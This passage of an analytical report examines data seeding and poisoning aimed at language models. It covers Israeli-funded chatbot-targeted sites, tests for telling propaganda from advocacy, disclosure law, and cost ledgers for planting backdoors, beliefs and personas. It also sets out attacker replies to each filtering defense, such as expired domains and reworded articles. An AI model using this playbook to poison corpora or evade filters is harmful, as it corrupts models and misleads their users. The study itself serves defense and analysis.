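Some models are used without web search. For example, a company may run a downloaded model on its own computers or use one to sort customer emails. Anyone who wants to influence the model in these cases has to do so through its training or the documents the company supplies.

Targeting training data also suits seeders who can wait. The Ballot Brief had to take effect before November 3, and a model trained on its pages would have come out after the election. A government that wants future models to repeat its account of a war has no such deadline. Its articles may stay in archives after search engines have blocked the sites, and they could influence models for years if they get through filtering and their effect survives post-training.

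Seeders who want to change a model's character have the strongest reason to choose training. A chatbot may search the web to find out which kettle lasts longest, but it doesn't normally do so to decide whether to be honest. People who publish stories about trustworthy AI therefore have little to gain from retrieval. Training is still a slow route, and they may never learn whether their stories made a difference.

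## Where does seeding end and legitimate persuasion begin?

If seeding means publishing text to change future models, it includes both people who publish stories about trustworthy AI and many propagandists, and few developers would want to keep both out. The defenses described so far make the two groups harder to tell apart. A kettle manufacturer that gets past every defense will have published varied, well-written articles on established sites and earned links to them. If it also signs the articles and gets its facts right, it is doing what any advocate does.

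A developer who can't tell seeders from advocates risks discarding good training data. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 other articles about kettles are honest product advice, as polished as the manufacturer's 650. A filter strict enough to remove the 650 will probably remove the 500 too, leaving the model to learn about kettles from worse-written articles. The developer therefore needs to separate seeders from advocates by something other than quality.

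### What Israel's contractors filed

Israel's campaigns make good test cases because the contractors' filings are public. Two of the contractors, Clock Tower X and Piro, work for the Israeli government through Havas Media Germany, part of a French advertising group. Clock Tower X runs the labeled pro-Israel sites described earlier. Piro, a New York media company, runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looks like a think tank's.

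| Contract document | Sum | Work described |
|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X, September 2025 | $6 million to the end of 2025 | Content mostly for young Americans, shown at least 50 million times a month, plus websites for "GPT framing results" |
| Clock Tower X, December 2025 | Total raised to $9 million | Update to the same contract |
| Clock Tower X, June 2026 | $4.5 million a month, April to October | "Digital Advertising" for a campaign against antisemitism |
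| Piro, April 2026 | $900,000 | A "digital storytelling" pilot, mostly video |
| Piro, June 2026 | $100,000 | Two months of work |

The first two sums come from Sludge, a news site that covers lobbying, in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025), and *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026). The seven payments in Clock Tower X's June 2026 filing add up to $31.5 million, about two-thirds of the $46.5 million total. The filing lists all seven as advertising, with no mention of AI, so work aimed at chatbots may be only a small part of the contract.

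Piro's larger order, for $900,000, doesn't mention AI either. It sets aside $400,000 for video production, according to the company's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026) links the Hanover Institute's articles to the $100,000 order instead. According to *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026), the institute posted 124 reports between August 6 and 14, totaling more than 560,000 words. If the $100,000 paid only for those, each cost about $800, but the real figure is probably lower because more reports followed.

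Little of this text may have reached training data so far. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported in August 2026 that Common Crawl had captured pages from Clock Tower X's sites 912 times between January and June. If 5% of those captures were included, as in the kettle example, about 46 would end up in a corpus. SecurityLab found no evidence that the Hanover Institute's reports had entered any model's training data.

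### Five possible tests

The obvious first test is whether a claim is false. A developer would lose nothing of value by removing the Reddit community's false story about Donald Trump and rabies. The Hanover Institute is harder to judge this way because it cites real sources, including the World Bank and UN agencies. One of its studies counted statements in popular videos that settled a disputed question about Israel and the Palestinians, and found 30 that favored the Palestinian side and 19 that favored the Israeli side. Another of its reports called the theory that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents "weak and full of exceptions", although Israel's prime minister has promoted that theory, as Responsible Statecraft noted in *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*.

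The institute persuades mainly through framing. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes the institute's article on whether Israel has a policy of starvation in Gaza. The institute acknowledges that several organizations have concluded it does, then argues that another organization reaching the same conclusion would add no new kind of evidence. A fact-checker who examined one sentence at a time would probably miss the effect of such arguments. Sentence-by-sentence fact-checking would also reject novels about kind AI, because they are fiction.

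**Hidden sponsorship** would have counted against the Hanover Institute when it started, because it claimed on its site to have no outside funding. After reporters wrote about it, the institute acknowledged Piro, Havas and the Israeli government's advertising agency on the site, but said the sponsor did not choose topics, read drafts or approve conclusions.

Clock Tower X's sites pass this test, yet people who get their content through an AI search engine may still not learn who paid for it. *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the news outlet Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. The answer was yes, and its top source was Allyvia, one of Clock Tower X's sites. Allyvia's footer names the State of Israel, but Perplexity's answer did not disclose that a government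 had paid for the page.

**Faked independence** is a separate problem, because a site can name its sponsor in a footer and still pose as an independent organization. An influence campaign targeting North Americans that Michigan Public (2024) described rightly fails a test for faked independence, since its fake accounts mostly interacted with other fake accounts. Clock Tower X also does badly on this test, because its sites each have their own name and supposed mission. But RT passes, because it publishes as a Russian state broadcaster. Chatbots in the Latvian election study cited such openly Russian sources far more than Pravda, so a developer that checked only for faked independence would miss the larger influence.

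**Automation and volume** make the Hanover Institute look suspicious, but a test based on them would also catch openly benevolent projects. The institute published 73 reports in two days. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the institute's reports through an AI-text detector, which flagged 11 as machine-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. But in 2025, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander's grants program gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well, a job nobody could do for $1 a novel without automation.

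A rich seeder can pass this test by hiring human writers. At an assumed $200 an article, Clock Tower X's first $9 million would have bought 45,000 articles. A developer that penalized only automated text would mostly stop seeders who couldn't afford writers.

The criterion of **intent to reach machines** fits Clock Tower X well. Its partner Market Brew built a simulated AI platform to see which pages a chatbot would pick up, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). The criterion also fits Poison Fountain.

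Many harmless writers have the same intent. The economist Tyler Cowen has said that he writes partly for AI readers. Cleat, a site about government contracts, has a page on a national anti-smoking campaign with a note directing language models to a condensed version of the site. Piro sells brands a service called AI Story Optimization, which identifies the pages that chatbots rely on and strengthens those pages' coverage of the brand. A Havas executive told Digiday that clients could not safely ignore such services, although another agency's search specialist called the measurements behind them "directional at best". If developers excluded every page written with chatbots in mind, they would lose a growing share of ordinary business websites.

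Outsiders also rarely know what a writer intended. They know Clock Tower X's aim because it filed a contract, but most companies never publish their contracts.

Hidden sponsorship and faked independence are the best reasons to remove text, because both deceive people about who is speaking. Falsehood is also a good reason when the claim is easy to check. Volume and intent are better reasons to investigate text than to remove it. By these standards, the Hanover Institute deserved exclusion when it denied having outside funding. Now that it names its sponsor, a developer could reasonably keep some of its reports, but shouldn't count 124 of them as 124 independent opinions.

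### Is persuading a model ordinary speech?

Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can directly persuade an AI system. He said his work is about "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of it". Brad Parscale of Clock Tower X told the Washington Examiner that getting accurate information into AI systems was "ethical and critical" because they shape public understanding. On this view, writing for a model is no different from a press officer writing for reporters or a shop writing for search engines, as long as the writer is open about it.

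This argument is strongest when existing coverage is thin or one-sided. A model trained only on text by people who never thought about models would still have biases, and the people those biases hurt would have no way to respond. A developer that excluded all advocacy would also have to decide what counts as advocacy, which would give it great power over political debate.

The opposing argument is that a model doesn't examine a source as a person would. Someone who visits the Hanover Institute's site can see that the reports have no authors and that dozens appeared on the same day. A chatbot can restate one of those reports confidently in its own words. Clock Tower X's sites have so few human visitors that an error could easily go unnoticed. Alice Lee of NewsGuard told Responsible Statecraft that the Hanover site was "a perfect mimicry" of a credible think tank. The site also includes statistics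 and citations, which make language models more likely to use a source.

Developers can restore some of that scrutiny. In a test described by SecurityLab, ChatGPT with web search found several Hanover reports but also warned that the site's origin and funding were disputed. Such warnings are much harder to give about material learned in training, because a model usually can't trace what it learned to a particular page. The lack of scrutiny is therefore a stronger objection to seeding training data than to influencing search. In both cases, though, the harm comes largely from losing the sponsor's name, so disclosing it on the original page is only a partial defense.

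### Do disclosure rules reach text written for crawlers?

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act probably applies even to pages that few people read, because it covers work intended to influence "any section of the public within the United States" on policy, and a page can influence people through a chatbot. Piro's filing describes its work as "intended to influence the U.S. public". But a foreign government that paid for stories meant to change only a model's character might argue that it was not trying to influence the public.

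The act requires conspicuous labels, according to a copy of what appears to be the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But it doesn't require chatbots to repeat the labels, and text extraction can remove them before the text reaches a chatbot. Regulators could ask for the sponsor's name in the first sentence of each article, where extraction would normally keep it. This would cost the publisher almost nothing, but nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained on such articles would give their claims less credence.

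The act also doesn't cover Americans working for themselves or for domestic clients. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, describes a consulting firm's pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots and paid placements on sites that chatbots already cite. Reuters did not establish whether the campaign accepted. Election rules may still require paid placements to name their sponsor.

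Advertising law covers the kettle manufacturer. A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in 2024 bars a business from presenting a review site it controls as independent. The manufacturer would break that rule by posing as an independent reviewer, whether it wrote for shoppers or crawlers. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation, so one violation could cost more than the $18,000 campaign. But regulators often learn of deception from complaints, and a site with almost no human visitors will generate few complaints.

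In the European Union, rules that took effect in October 2025 require political advertisements to name their sponsors. These rules, too, apply to the advertisement itself and don't guarantee that a model repeating its claims will name the sponsor.

### Honest seeders or rich ones

Developers can encourage openness through how they treat labeled text. Suppose a developer gives text from declared sponsors a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and gives other text a weight of 1. It removes all the text of any hidden sponsor it catches, and catches a fraction *q* of them. If influence is proportional to weight, a seeder does better by declaring its sponsor when:

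**w > 1 − q**

If a developer catches 30% of hidden sponsors, text with a declared sponsor must keep more than 70% of its weight, or seeders will gain more by hiding. If the developer halves the weight of declared text, it must catch more than half of hidden sponsors to remove that incentive. Penalizing open seeders too heavily therefore makes the problem worse by encouraging them to hide.

Defenses that reward accuracy and openness reduce the harm even when seeding continues. If the kettle manufacturer signs its articles and reports its test results accurately, a model trained on them may learn something useful. The articles could still crowd out other views, so a developer might limit how much text it takes from any one sponsor and count all of Clock Tower X's sites together.

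Other defenses mainly favor those with more money. A small charity can name its funders at no cost, but it can't spend $183,500 on aged domains and strong links, as the manufacturer might. Reuters found that political consultants charge from hundreds of dollars a month for basic monitoring of chatbots to tens of thousands for advice and paid media. Werdmuller asks whether "moneyed interests" will inevitably dominate the contest. The Ballot Brief is run by one man, which suggests that they don't yet. But they could if developers trusted only sites with expensive reputations, because a manufacturer with a good kettle would then lose to a richer rival with a worse one.

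## What does influence cost each side as both adapt?

How much a rich rival would have to spend depends on what it wants to change. Published prices for seeding text are scarce. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, gives only one price in its discussion of data poisoning, the $60 mentioned earlier for tampering with image datasets. An estimate for text therefore has to combine measured rates with assumed prices.

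### Three campaigns in one ledger

Consider three campaigns against a model with 100 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A saboteur plants a simple backdoor. The kettle manufacturer tries to convince models that its kettle works best at high altitude, an obscure subject with only 100 other articles in the corpus. Volunteers write stories to make future assistants behave better. The cost of each campaign is:

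**((n ÷ p) × c + R) ÷ s**

The symbols are defined as before, and the first five rows of the table give *n*, *p*, *c*, *R* and *s*, in that order. Each has a central figure with a range in brackets, and (a) marks an assumption.

| | Backdoor | Obscure belief | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents needed | 250 (250–500) | 900 (a) (100–10,000) | 7.5 million (75,000 (a)–200 million) |
| Inclusion probability | 5% (a) (0.1–50%) | 5% (a) (0.1–50%) | 5% (a) (0.1–50%) |
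| Publishing one document | $1 (a) ($0.10–10 (a)) | $1 (a) ($0.10–10 (a)) | $1 (a) ($0.10–10 (a)) |
| Reputation | $120 (a) (up to $183,500) | $120 (a) (up to $183,500) | $120 (a) (up to $183,500) |
| Share that survives post-training | 100% (50% (a)–100%) | 20% (0–50%) | 70% (0–70%) |
| **Spending** | **$5,120** | **$18,120** | **$150 million** |
| **Cost per full-sized effect** | **$5,120** | **$90,600** | **$214 million** |

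The 900 kettle articles would make up 90% of the text on their subject. At that share, models in *Layer of Truth* gave the false answer more than half the time. The persona figure is the number of documents Tice and colleagues used, and 200 million would be 1% of this larger corpus. The $120 pays for ten new domains.

The price in the bottom row is for comparing campaigns. Paying it wouldn't buy the full effect, because in Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger doses did little to restore what post-training removed.

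The next table shows how the bottom row changes when one factor moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

| Factor that changes | Backdoor | Obscure belief | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents needed | $5,120–10,120 | $10,600–1 million | $2.1 million–5.7 billion |
| Inclusion probability | $620–250,000 | $9,600–4.5 million | $21 million–10.7 billion |
| Publishing cost | $620–50,000 | $9,600–900,000 | $21 million–2.1 billion |
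| Reputation | $5,120–188,500 | $90,600–1 million | Almost no change |
| Survival | $5,120–10,240 | $36,000–no limit | $214 million–no limit |

Inclusion probability matters most for the backdoor, changing its price by a factor of about 400. Survival matters most for the belief and the persona because it may be zero, in which case no budget is large enough. Reputation matters only for the two smaller campaigns because its cost doesn't grow with volume.

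These ranges are too wide for budgeting. The backdoor would cost anywhere from $170, if every factor favored the saboteur, to about $10 million, if every factor went the other way. The ranking of the three campaigns by cost is more reliable than the prices, since the central estimate for the persona is about 40,000 times that for the backdoor.

### The developer's bill

| | Seeder spends | Screening | Correction | Lost data |
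|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | $5,120 | $78,000 (a) | $14 million to retrain | 10 million clean documents (a), $9,000 to replace |
| Obscure belief | $18,120 | Same pass | $1,000 (a) | Perhaps all 100 honest articles |
| Persona | $150 million | Same pass | $51,000 (a) | Up to 9.3% of the corpus, $840,000 to replace |

The screening figure is for the staged review described earlier, including its hypothetical detector. One pass looks for all three campaigns and any others. The persona correction adds a billion tokens at the end of training, half of them newly written, and $50,000 of staff time. The 9.3% is the share that Tice and colleagues' keyword list flagged when they tried to remove discussion of AI. Replacement costs assume text from a small AI model, which is a poor substitute for text on subjects that only people have written about.

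The backdoor is the worst case for the developer, because repairing it would cost about 2,700 times what the saboteur spent. The persona campaign favors the developer, which can write its own late-stage text for a tiny fraction of what the volunteers spend. The belief falls in between, since it is cheap to correct but somebody has to notice it first.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) explains why a developer that discovers a backdoor rarely saves much by going back to a copy of the model from before it read the seeded text. If 250 seeded documents are scattered at random through training, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way in, so a copy that is certain to be clean is barely trained. Going back is cheap only if the seeded documents arrived together, in a batch the developer can identify.

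Repairing the model directly has a cost that benchmarks tend to hide. Xu and colleagues applied eight backdoor-removal methods to poisoned image classifiers and to nearly identical models without a backdoor. Seven of the methods made the clean models less accurate, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of them. A developer that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor should therefore expect to lose:

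**(1 − k) × loss on a clean model + k × loss on a poisoned model**

Here *k* is the chance that the model is poisoned. Benchmarks usually report only the loss on the poisoned model, which is the right figure when *k* is 1. In four pairs of methods, the one with the smaller loss on poisoned models had the larger expected loss when *k* was below 24%. The formula also applies to language models, but the percentages don't, because they come from small image models.

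### Moves and replies

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who adapts to it. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get a message through, and makes them only if:

**cost of the cheapest disguise < gain from getting through**

In one experiment with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterward. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 164.

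The game suggests that a developer should rely on the signals that are most expensive to fake. Rewording an article costs a fraction of a cent, while a link from a strong site costs thousands of dollars. But this result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that nobody has tampered with the filter's training examples. Seeders could tamper with them, since some quality classifiers are trained on popular Reddit posts.

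The table applies the same reasoning to the high-altitude kettle, with the developer adding one defense at a time.

| Developer's move | Developer's added cost | Seeder's cheapest reply | Seeder's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deduplication:** remove near copies | None, as this is standard | Have a small model word each article differently, for $9 | $18,120 |
| **Quality scores:** use a private classifier that halves the inclusion probability (a) | $10,500 | Publish twice as many articles | $36,120 |
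| **Domain age:** discount new domains | $4,000 (a) | Buy ten expired domains | $63,000 |
| **Links:** discount sites that lack strong links | $4,000 (a) | Move to free platforms, which delete half the posts (a) | $72,360 |
| **Platform weighting:** count only established accounts, and two articles from each (a) | $8,000 (a) | Return to the expired domains and buy 50 strong links | $219,500 |

When the developer starts checking links, the manufacturer could keep its own sites for $219,500, but posting 72,000 articles from 3,600 new accounts would cost only $72,360. The link check alone therefore adds just $9,360 to the manufacturer's costs. If the developer also adds platform weighting, the manufacturer would need 36,000 established accounts, which would cost $504,000 even at $14 each, the lowest median price in the earlier comparison. Using its own sites would then be cheaper, at $147,140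 more than posting from new accounts had cost. The link check thus raises the manufacturer's costs far more when the developer combines it with platform weighting.

Over the whole sequence, the developer spends $26,500 and the manufacturer's costs rise by $201,380, or $7.60 for each dollar the developer spends. Xu and colleagues call for this kind of exchange rate and found no defense paper that reports one. The rate here depends heavily on the assumptions. It also leaves out what is probably the developer's largest loss, the text of honest newcomers, obscure sites and people who post a lot.

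An attacker who plans ahead can defeat one of these steps, the domain-age check. If the manufacturer had registered its domains five years in advance, the check would have added only $480 to its costs.

The two sides may never reach a stable outcome. When Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a spam filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels. The spammer added words to make messages look innocent, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam, and the spammer dropped them. Because the filter learned only from the latest round, it then treated the words as innocent again. A developer that trains its classifier only on recent campaigns could have the same problem, and keeping examples from old campaigns would help avoid it.

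### Who guards the wall?

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare computer security to the defense of a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of wall during a siege, the city's safety depends only on the laziest family. If champions decide the conflict in single combat, it depends only on the best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on everyone's combined effort.

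Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* works out what happens in each case when people choose their own effort. With a wall, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level of protection for everyone, and adding people makes the system less reliable. With combined effort, the person with the most to gain does all the work and the others free ride.

Defense against a backdoor is only as strong as its weakest point, because 250 documents can come through any gap. Defense against a planted belief depends more on the combined effort of everyone who writes about the subject. To keep supplying nine-tenths of the text on high-altitude kettles, the manufacturer needs to get nine more articles into the corpus for every honest one added, so honest writers raise its costs without knowing that it exists.

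When the weakest defense decides the outcome, defenders have the advantage that none of them can leave the job to someone else. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that people fall least short of the ideal effort in this case, and furthest short when only the best contribution counts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern of free riding in experiments. Investigating a campaign is close to the second case, because one good investigation protects every developer. The theory therefore predicts that developers will wait for one another to investigate, as they seem to.

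A defense works only if the people running it want to keep attackers out. A press-release wire earns a fee from the manufacturer and loses nothing when a chatbot recommends the wrong kettle. Anderson and Moore argue that systems tend to fail when the people guarding them are not the ones who suffer from the failure. In the United States, banks generally had to refund disputed card withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually blame the customer, so their staff grew careless, and they suffered more fraud than American banks despite spending more on security.

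Customers may not reward good defenses either. Anderson and Moore explain that software buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones, so they won't pay extra for security. Someone choosing between two chatbots likewise can't see which developer screened its training data more carefully.

Varian also considers a single defender facing a single attacker. Each pays a fixed price per unit of effort, and the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. The attacker gives up if:

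**defender's unit cost ÷ defender's stake < attacker's unit cost ÷ attacker's stake**

If the cost of a unit of effort, divided by what is at stake, is higher for the attacker than for the defender, the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away. If it is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker continues. Suppose a unit of effort costs either side $10,000. A developer that would lose $100,000 from a compromised model has a ratio of 0.1. A manufacturer that stands to gain $50,000 has a ratio of 0.2 and gives up, while a government that values success at $10 million has a ratio of 0.001 and carries on. These figures are invented, and real seeders can't observe a developer's effort as easily as this example assumes. Still, it explains how the same defenses could stop a company and fail against a state.

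### What favors seeders

Seeders need only one open route. The rounds above support this, since most of the added cost came with the last step. But the route has to carry enough text. Comments, for example, can carry a short trigger but not 900 full articles.

Because text is also nearly free, Xu and colleagues conclude that filtering is only a "constant-factor tax". They don't consider it a barrier at web scale, since a saboteur can submit more documents.

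How much a filter raises the saboteur's costs depends on the price of publishing each document. If a new filter removed 99% of the seeded documents that would otherwise have reached the corpus, the saboteur would have to publish 500,000 documents. That would cost $500,000 at $1 each, or $5,000 at one cent each. These figures assume that the filter judges each document independently, which isn't true if the developer blocks whole sites.

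Seeders' main advantage is that the number of documents they need may not grow with the corpus. Xu and colleagues reproduced this effect in a 410-million-parameter model, where a backdoor worked almost every time with 250 documents and grew no stronger with up to 5,000. A saboteur therefore gains little from adding more documents, except as insurance in case filters remove some. But this evidence covers only simple backdoors. The general damage that Halder and colleagues measured depended on the corrupted share of the corpus, so activists seeking that kind of damage must pay for more documents as corpora grow.

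### The last move

Developers have the advantage of training after seeders have published. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied how much this advantage matters when the company training the model is the threat to privacy. Two tools, Fawkes and LowKey, let people alter their photos slightly before posting them, so that facial recognition systems trained on the photos would fail to identify those people. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads.

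The tools worked against an ordinary system, which misidentified people who used them 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for other people. The researchers then made their own altered photos with the tools and trained the system on them. Its error rate for people who used the tools fell to the average for everyone else. A separate detector recognized altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

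A company could also wait. The first version of Fawkes failed against nearly every system it hadn't been designed to fool. An updated version worked on several, but failed against one that researchers published a month before the update. People who switched to the new version couldn't protect themselves either, because the company already had their older photos. When half of a person's photos had been processed with each version, the system the update was designed to fool made errors only 6% of the time.

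Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because a published photo stays the same while the company's methods keep improving. Similarly, the manufacturer can't reword its 18,000 articles once they are archived, so a developer can run next year's detector on this year's crawl.

The comparison with text is weaker in other ways. A better system can recognize the person in an altered photo because the face is still there, but an article about high-altitude kettles contains no correct answer for a better model to find. Better language models may learn more from each seeded document, as Hu and colleagues found with backdoors. A face-recognition company can also use only photos from before the first photo-altering tool appeared, since faces change slowly, but a developer that ignored recent text would have a model that knew nothing about recent events.

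Moving last also lets developers protect only the models they haven't trained yet. If a better detector appears next year, the manufacturer may already have had a year of influence. In retrieval, seeders move last instead, because they adjust their pages after a developer releases a chatbot. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make a similar point about people who change their appearance to fool a finished system.

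Developers also control the order and weight of training data, which is why they can counter the persona campaign in the ledger cheaply. This control helps less against a backdoor whose trigger they don't know.

Developers also benefit because seeders usually can't tell whether their seeding worked. The exception is a saboteur, who can enter the trigger once and see whether the model produces gibberish.

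### When AI gets cheaper and stronger

Cheaper AI helps the developer more than the manufacturer, which already pays only $9 to generate 18,000 articles. If token prices fell a hundredfold, the developer could screen the whole corpus with a large model for $47,000 instead of $4.7 million. That is less than the staged review in the ledger costs. The developer could then check the content of every document, instead of relying on a small classifier that mostly detects style.

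AI agents could also take over publishing, which includes building sites, running accounts and checking that crawlers visit. Suppose this cut the cost of an article from $1 to $0.10.

| Developer's defenses | Manufacturer's cost at $1 an article | At $0.10 an article |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication only | $18,120 | $1,920 |
| All five | $219,500 | $187,100 |

With weak defenses, the cost falls by 89%. With all five defenses, it falls by only 15%, because most of the money goes on domains and links, whose prices don't depend on the cost of AI. Agents might still find cheaper ways to get those links. For example, an agent could run a useful kettle site for years and earn links that a manufacturer would now have to buy, though readers would also benefit from the site.

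In the experiments so far, larger models learned some backdoors more reliably but kept less of a seeded brand preference after post-training. If both trends continued, sabotage would get cheaper and brand seeding more expensive. The six models that Zhang and colleagues tested were poor at spotting factual errors, but stronger models may do better. Better error detection would help against Poison Fountain's faulty text, but not against a paid review with no errors.

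Cheaper computing would lower the $14 million cost of retraining after a backdoor, unless the developer used the savings to train a larger model.
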